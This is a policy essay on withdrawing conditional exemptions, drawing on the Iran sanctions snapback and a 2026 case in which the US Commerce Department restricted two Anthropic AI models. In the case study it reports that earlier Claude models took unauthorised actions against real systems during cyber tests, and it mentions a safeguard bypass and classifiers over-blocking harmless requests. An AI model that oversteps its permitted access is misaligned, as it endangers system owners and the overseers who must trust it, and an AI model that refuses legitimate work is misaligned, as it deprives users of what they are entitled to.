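Russia, China and Iran deny that the sanctions ever returned. They argue, among other things, that the three European countries skipped the deal's dispute procedure. Under that procedure, a complaint should go to a joint commission, then to foreign ministers and possibly to an advisory board, with 15 days for each. The Europeans started this process in 2020, but the commission never met. Britain answered that Resolution 2231 requires only a notice. Sedehi points out that the Europeans themselves had once argued that Iran could not reduce its commitments without first exhausting the procedure.

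Britain's reading fits the resolution's wording better, because the paragraph on snapback does not mention the earlier steps. But the deal is annexed to the resolution, so the opposing view has some basis. One sentence on whether a participant had to complete the dispute procedure first would have settled the matter.

The three countries also argue that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves. The United States left it in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, and Iran says that the Europeans then failed to deliver the trade they had promised. The International Court of Justice has been reluctant to refuse claims on the ground that the claimant also behaved badly. The objection is still serious as a matter of fairness, because Iran began to exceed the limits only after it had lost much of what it had received for accepting them. An authority that grants an exemption should therefore specify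 what happens to the holder's promise if the authority withdraws the benefit first.

Countries had already disputed who could complain. In 2020, two years after leaving the deal, the United States argued in a document published by the United Nations (2020) that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant and gave it a permanent right to trigger snapback. Most of the council disagreed, and sanctions did not return that year. The drafters could have avoided the dispute by saying whether a country that leaves the deal loses that right.

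#### Sanctions without enforcement

According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), one group of countries still considers all the old sanctions binding, while Russia, China and Iran say that Resolution 2231 simply expired on 18 October 2025. The Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* reports that Iran repeated its view in a letter of 2 December 2026.

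Snapback formally restored the sanctions, but Russia and China can still obstruct their enforcement. The council's sanctions committee works by consensus, so either country can stop it from listing a company or examining a violation. In September 2026 the committee had no chair, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). On 17 September the two countries vetoed an extension for the panel of experts meant to monitor the sanctions, although 11 members voted for it (Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). In *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*, Britain's ambassador, MacIntosh, said that the sanctions remained "fully in force" but accepted that the panel would no longer operate. The United States now wants a separate monitoring body outside the council's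 control, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

The original design could have included a similar arrangement. If the return of the sanctions had also automatically restored the expert panel for, say, five years, Russia and China would have needed a new resolution to end it early, and the other permanent members could have vetoed that resolution.

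Inspections have not recovered either. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors in June 2025 because of the Israeli and American attacks on Iran, two months before the snapback notice, but the return of sanctions has not restored inspections. In October 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that inspectors had access only to the Bushehr power plant and could not verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Iran's duty to admit them comes from a separate agreement and still applies. Losing the relief also removed one of Iran's reasons to cooperate, and an authority should expect the same of any holder that has no further benefits to lose.

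### A ladder of responses

Reagan's choice in January 1988 was between ending aid and excusing the breach, and the Europeans faced a similar choice over Iran for six years. An authority is more likely to act if it has smaller steps available. For Marram, they could look like this:

| Step | What leads to it | What the regulator does | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | An unexplained sign, such as unusually high electricity use | Asks for an explanation, orders Marram to preserve its records and arranges a second check | 7 days to answer |
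| Cure period | A breach that Marram can put right, such as a late report | Orders a correction | 30 days |
| Suspension | A refused inspection, or credible evidence of an undeclared training run | Stops all training under the exemption | At once, for up to 60 days |
| Revocation | A confirmed serious breach, or repeated smaller ones | Ends the exemption, so that Marram needs a licence | Decision before the suspension ends |
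| Penalty | A confirmed breach that was deliberate or negligent | Imposes a fine and restricts the use of any model that resulted | After a hearing |
| Expiry unless renewed | The end of the term | Lets the exemption end unless an independent panel finds that Marram has complied | Every year |

The regulator should be able to skip steps. If it suspects an undeclared run, it should send inspectors before asking questions, because a query gives a dishonest company a week to hide evidence.

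A cure period is reasonable only for a breach that the company can undo. The SANDBOX Act's cure period of at least 30 days would suit a missing report, but Marram could not undo a finished training run, and it could use the cure period to complete an unfinished one.

Suspension needs less proof than revocation because a wrongful suspension costs less than a wrongful revocation. Suppose that wrongly suspending Marram would cost it $5 million, while failing to suspend it during a real breach would do $50 million of damage. Suspension is then worthwhile if the chance of a real breach exceeds 5 ÷ (5 + 50), or about 9%. A single alarm has a 27% chance of being real, so it is enough to justify suspension. If a wrongful revocation would cost Marram $400 million and a failure to revoke after a real breach would cost the public $100 million, the threshold for revocation is 400 ÷ (400 + 100), or 80%.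 Two independent alarms would justify revocation because together they have an 87% chance of indicating a real breach, but a single alarm would not.

These figures leave out catastrophic harm. If a forbidden model might cause damage on a huge scale, both thresholds fall, and much weaker evidence could justify revocation.

The penalty should cover the model as well as the money, because revocation would leave Marram with whatever it had trained. The regulator therefore needs the power to prohibit the model's use or order its deletion. Consumer law provides a precedent, since in 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete algorithms it had developed with users' photos without proper consent. Deletion would remove much of Marram's gain, though its engineers would still remember how they had built the model.

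A lower penalty for companies that report themselves can raise p. If the full penalty is $2 billion and the overall risk of punishment is 32%, a company that has already cheated faces an expected loss of $640 million. If the penalty after confessing were $550 million, the company would expect to save money by confessing, but would still pay more than the $500 million it gained by cheating. The discount should end once an investigation has begun, or companies will wait to see whether anyone notices.

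### Automatic triggers and discretion

The main advantage of an automatic trigger is that withdrawal doesn't depend on officials' willingness to act. Officials who approved the exemption, or who want to keep a good relationship with its holder, have reasons to give the holder another chance. India understood the value of leaving the decision to officials when it demanded a "clean" waiver from the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2008.

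But an automatic penalty shifts the pressure to whoever establishes the facts. The Pressler amendment left the president no choice about aid if he could not sign the certificate, so the dispute became about what counted as possession. The Wilson Center found that American officials feared hearing the truth from Pakistan, because they could not then have certified that it was not developing nuclear weapons. An automatic rule can also reduce p by giving the authority a reason not to investigate.

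Automatic triggers also work badly in unclear cases. A rule that revoked Marram's exemption after any reading above 10^26 operations would punish Marram as harshly for a faulty meter as for a secret data centre. And a company that knows the exact trigger can stay just below it while defeating its purpose, for example by splitting one large project between several models.

It is better to automate the steps that are easy to reverse and leave the severe ones to judgement. A missed report or a refused inspection should suspend the exemption automatically, because both are easy to establish and Marram can end the suspension by complying. An independent inspector should certify compliance, rather than the minister, who wants Marram to succeed.

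When deciding on revocation and fines, the regulator needs discretion to consider how serious the breach was and whether Marram intended it. But the exemption should end unless the regulator publishes a reasoned decision to restore it within 60 days of suspending it. The regulator could still excuse Marram, but it would have to do so openly and in time for a court or a legislature to object. Marram should also have a right to a quick appeal, since it could otherwise lose its exemption because an honest regulator was too short of staff to meet the deadline.

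## A case judged step by step: the 2026 export restriction on two Anthropic models

The US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's AI models in June 2026 and lifted the restriction 18 days later in return for promises. It published very little at the time, whereas Marram's regulator would have to publish its reasons before restoring an exemption.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Anthropic reserved it for Project Glasswing, a programme in which vetted organisations use the model for cyber defence.

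A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government test frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it imposed no mandatory licensing, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and their findings reached the government. The administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A Politico report cited in Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) says the company had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

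On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, in the United States or abroad. The order threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Spencer Fane's lawyers say Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check users' nationality that quickly, so it shut both models down for everyone.

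On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 US institutions, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. Fable 5 stayed restricted. Four days later he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

The June 26 letter was an ordinary exemption because it released only certain users from a licence requirement that remained in force. The June 30 letter is harder to classify. It withdrew an order that had applied only to Anthropic, which put the company back under the same rules as its rivals. But Anthropic escaped the order by making promises and could face it again if it breaks them, so the questions for judging a conditional exemption still apply.

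### The evidence before the decision

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier against the behaviour Amazon had found, and that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts behind this figure. A persistent attacker could still get through occasionally, but Anthropic says those few responses are not detailed enough to help. The figure is good evidence that the company fixed the reported fault, but it does not cover other ways past the safeguards. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

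Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that the order had treated as inadequate. CAISI's findings are not public. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier that month to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. The public therefore has to rely on statements from Anthropic, which wanted the restriction lifted, and from the department, which had already decided to lift it.

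Anthropic's claim about the original danger is easier for others to test. The company found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 identified in Amazon's report. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also describes the capabilities in the report as not cutting-edge. The government's concern was still reasonable, because Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with more safeguards, and a broader bypass would have given the public most of what Anthropic was reserving for vetted defenders. That risk justified urgent testing but only weakly supported a worldwide shutdown.

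### Two lists of promises

Lutnick named three commitments in the June 30 letter, which Reuters quoted in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* (Hindustan Times). Anthropic published its own list of four the same day, which overlaps with Lutnick's but does not match it.

| Subject | Lutnick's letter | Anthropic's announcement | Could an outsider check it? |
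|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing risks | "Proactively detect and address" the models' security risks | Investigate significant bypasses and misuse quickly | Partly; researchers can attack the public model, but neither text sets a standard |
| Testing before release | Work "diligently" with the government on releases, including those of future models | Give chosen government partners early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards | CAISI could; the public could only if somebody disclosed it |
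| Reporting | Tell the government of "any malicious activity" | Tell the government of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share threat reports before publishing them | Rarely; most of the evidence is in Anthropic's logs |
| Joint research | Not mentioned | Provide dedicated teams and a "significant" amount of computing | The government could, if the two sides had agreed an amount |
| Common standards | Work with the government on protocols and standards | Help write a voluntary standard for the industry | Yes, once drafts are public |

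Early access is the most valuable promise, and it appears clearly only in Anthropic's list. If Anthropic stopped providing it, it could argue that it was still working "diligently" on releases. Commerce could answer that the published promise was one of the commitments the letter referred to. Public information doesn't settle which of them would be right.

Lutnick's version of the reporting promise has the opposite fault of being too broad to keep. Suppose 100 million people use the models and one in 100,000 tries something malicious each month. Anthropic would have to make 1,000 reports a month, most of them about clumsy attempts that the safeguards had already stopped. If it reported only the serious ones, as its own version of the promise implies, it would breach the letter from the first month, and Commerce would always have grounds to act.

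Anthropic was also already doing some of what it promised. It acknowledges that its list includes existing work, and CAISI had tested its classifiers before the release of earlier models. A person close to the company told a Bloomberg columnist, whose article appeared in Mint, that Anthropic would now send staff to CAISI's offices and lend the agency computing power and safety testers. That sounds like a real increase, but nobody has published a baseline to measure it against.

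### Whether Commerce had the power

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm calls it unprecedented to base a worldwide requirement on these grounds, since the order also covered foreign civilians, including Canadians.

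It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user receives answers but never obtains the model's weights or code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best counterargument, that a foreign lab could copy much of the model by training its own on the answers. The essay responds persuasively that, under export rules, showing a program's compiled code to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though an expert can work backwards from it to the source code. Congress was also considering a bill to let Commerce regulate remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

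Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Lutnick withdrew it a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide.

Commerce needed no special authority to withdraw its own order. But it may have obtained promises by lifting a restriction it had no right to impose, which is close to the abuse of waivers that Coglianese and colleagues describe. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, made the pressure fairly explicit at a House hearing in July. He said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's voluntary route (S&P Global, 2026).

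Commerce did not restrict other companies' models that could find the same flaws. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at the government's request, without any public order.

### Whether the promises bind Anthropic

The June 30 letter makes the promises a condition. Its last paragraph, quoted by Spencer Fane, reserves the right to "reevaluate" the decision and the need for a licence if Anthropic fails "to adhere to its commitments". The letter states this condition more clearly than the Nuclear Suppliers Group's waiver for India does.

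But the same sentence lets Commerce reconsider if "circumstances change". Anthropic could therefore keep every promise and still have its models restricted again, which weakens its reason to comply. The letter does not define a breach or a change of circumstances. Spencer Fane's lawyers also note that Anthropic has no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

There appears to be no other way to enforce the commitments. The threatened penalties were for ignoring the licence requirement, so they would apply only after Commerce had restored it. Regulators might be able to use the law on deception against Anthropic's published list, but the words "significant" and "quickly" would be hard to litigate. Customers, who lost access for 18 days, gained no rights under the settlement.

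The threat of another order is still powerful. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. But an order hurts the people it is meant to protect. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the June order cut off cyber defenders in allied countries, and that the European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it. The more hospitals and banks rely on a model for their defence, the harder it will be for a secretary to switch it off over anything less than a disaster.

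### What the public record leaves out

Neither list sets a deadline or a measure of success. Anthropic promises to notify the government "quickly" of a serious bypass, which could mean within an hour or within a month. The 99% figure is the new classifier's result in June, and Anthropic did not promise to maintain it.

CAISI can test what Anthropic gives it, but it has no published right to inspect the company, read its logs or question its staff. By contrast, a Chinese factory that wanted American chipmaking tools under the validated end-user programme had to sign a letter accepting on-site reviews. Anthropic's undertakings extend to "future models" but have no end date or review schedule.

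Private terms may fill some of these gaps. Officials could enforce such terms, but neither Congress nor a court could easily tell whether the enforcement was fair.

### The argument over the process

In its defence, the government says it had to act fast and did so. Kessler told the House committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, and that such letters do not require the interagency review that licence applications receive. A Commerce spokesman emphasised that the department had resolved the matter in two weeks.

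Speed is a fair reason to skip consultation before an emergency order but a poor one for giving no explanation afterwards, and the department had 18 days to write one. The department could have kept the bypass secret while publishing the standard that Fable 5 had failed and would have to meet.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. The company argued that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the bypass, but its complaint about the process does not depend on how serious the bypass was.

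At the hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to the department making policy through private letters to individual companies, and the Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of funding more enforcement. CyberScoop reported that Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) argues that export controls were the wrong tool because they were built to govern things that cross borders, and an AI model can stay on an American server while people everywhere use it.

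Sam Altman of OpenAI said he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI was under similar limits at the time, so he was also defending his own business. His objection applies most strongly to the June 26 letter, which approved only US institutions and let Lutnick change the list "at any time". An official with that power can reward friendly companies and punish critics, which was a particular worry with Anthropic because it was already fighting the Pentagon in court.

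The government sometimes knows things about customers that a lab does not. According to Semafor, US officials had worried that one of Anthropic's partners, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company, was too closely linked to China. The Commerce Department could handle such cases by publishing criteria for access, letting labs apply them, and giving reasons when it objects to a particular customer.

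### Whether Anthropic has kept its word

Neither Commerce nor Anthropic appears to have published an assessment of compliance, so the evidence is indirect.

It is best for the promise on common standards. Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating bypasses from 0 to 4 and opened a programme through which researchers can report them. A bypass's score depends heavily on how much it gives an attacker beyond existing tools. That is sensible, but by Anthropic's account, weaker models could match the Amazon finding that led to the order. On that account, the finding would probably have scored 0. Before adopting a scale written mainly by the companies being judged, the government should test it on cases like this.

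The record on early access is patchier. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September after giving it to American testers but not to the UK's AI Security Institute, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This broke no promise on either list, since Anthropic had made those promises to the US government. The British institute was again among the testers of the next version in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names it and two other organisations as testers but does not mention CAISI, which may have tested the model without publicity.

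Anthropic and the British institute disclosed that earlier Claude models had taken unauthorised actions against real systems during cybersecurity tests. TechSpot reported that Anthropic paused its external cyber evaluations and added containment and monitoring before resuming them. That counts as addressing a new risk, but only after the models had acted, and it is unclear when the US government learned of it.

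The safeguards have changed too. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says it is just as well protected. This is possible because some of the requests Fable 5.1 blocked may have been harmless. For example, if it blocked 1,000 requests of which 50 were dangerous, Fable 5.2 could block 400 and still stop all 50. Only testing can show whether it does, and the undertakings do not require anyone to report the result.

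Commerce has apparently not restored the licence requirement. That might mean Anthropic has complied, or that nobody has checked. The White House accord of September, which Anthropic also signed, could help show which if the external auditor it calls for also examines these promises.

### The undertakings as checkable conditions

The redraft below assumes that Congress has given Commerce clear power over access to AI models. It also applies to Anthropic's competitors, because a condition that binds only one lab gives the others an advantage. The 99% figure is a starting point. CAISI should run trials before setting the final number, because safeguards are less likely to stop an unfamiliar attack than a known one. Anthropic said in June that it kept Fable customers' data for 30 days, so an inspector who came every three months would find most of the evidence gone. The draft requires longer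 storage, but only for requests that the safeguards have flagged.

> These conditions apply until 30 June 2027 to Anthropic and to any other developer whose model matches Fable 5 on the cybersecurity tests in Annex 1.
>
> 1. The developer will give CAISI access to each such model, with and without its safeguards, at least 30 days before release.
> 2. Every three months CAISI will attack the safeguards of the developer's public models using undisclosed methods. If the safeguards stop fewer than 99% of attempts at the tasks on a sealed list, the developer will fix the fault within 14 days or withdraw the model until it has.
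> 3. The developer will tell CAISI within 72 hours after any employee or contractor learns that someone has bypassed the safeguards to complete a task on the sealed list, or has used a model to break into a computer system.
> 4. The developer will keep flagged cybersecurity requests for 12 months. CAISI may inspect them and question staff at the developer's offices on two working days' notice.
> 5. CAISI will report publicly every six months on whether each developer has met each condition, without describing any bypass.
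> 6. Commerce may require a licence for a model if CAISI finds an uncorrected breach or a serious new danger. It will first give the developer written reasons and seven days to reply. In an emergency it may act at once, but the order will lapse after 14 days unless Commerce has heard the developer and published its reasons. The developer may appeal to a court.
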